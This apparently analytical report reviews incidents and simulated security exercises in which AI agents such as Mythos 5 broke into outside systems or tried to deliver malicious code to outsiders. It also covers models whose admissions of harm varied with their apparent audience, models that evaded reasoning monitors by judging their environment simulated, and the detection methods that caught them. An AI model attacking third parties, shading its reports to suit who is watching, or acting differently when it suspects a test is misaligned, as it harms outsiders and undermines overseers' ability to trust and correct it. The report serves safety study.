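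Alternatively, Mythos 5 may have known it could hurt strangers but given this little weight. An agent that obeyed direct orders but cared little about outsiders would behave much as Mythos 5 did in AISI's replays, where it ignored 16 clarifications and usually obeyed an order. This would be a fault in the agent's own values, not uncertainty about its principal's. The theory of assistance games doesn't cover such an agent, because it assumes that the machine already aims at what the human wants. The replays can't distinguish this explanation from the previous one, since both predict that the model will attack while able to say that it shouldn't.

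Mythos 5's answers also depended on their apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as private and in 13% otherwise. Anthropic regards this effect as small, but it matters to anyone who plans to rely on an agent's reports of its own knowledge.

### Checks that did not depend on the agent

AISI's incident was detected from outside the model. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The maintainer's refusal was a second safeguard, and it worked even though the maintainer knew nothing about the exercise.

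Monitors that rely on an agent's own account are less dependable. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A person who approves a command based on a misleading description makes the same mistake. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this sort of behaviour. Its cyberattack filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely, but it had switched them off for the exercises, as is usual in such testing.

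Cutting off internet access would have prevented every one of these break-ins, regardless of the model's information or goals. This is harder to do when the agent's job requires the internet. Similarly, Replit could restrict access to a live database, but an agent used to maintain that database would need access to it.

### What a handful of cases can support

AISI's replays show that agents can do harm even when someone has told them the relevant facts and wishes, but not how often this happens. The incidents themselves suggest very different rates. Anthropic found the six runs in its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of exercises where Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of roughly one in 23,500. Scientific American gives AISI's total as ten runs out of 122, or about one in 12.

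Neither figure is a rate for ordinary work, because all these agents had orders to break into something and their usual safeguards were off. People also report selectively. They report failures that are serious or strange, and seldom report the ones an agent avoided, for example by asking before it deleted a file. Published incidents therefore probably overstate the share of failures that asking or testing would miss. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's warning that its three incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison.

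Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises to look beyond single incidents. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 were between zero and 1%. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, it was mainly because of a practical obstacle, according to their reasoning. The other five mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

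Even Opus 5.5's rate is hard to interpret, because the newer Claude models more often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, and they might behave worse without that suspicion. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, so it might instead behave better in a situation it took to be real.

The results also vary with the design of the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The tests used different scenarios and measured different actions, but Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than its successors in both, so the ranking is better supported than any of the percentages.
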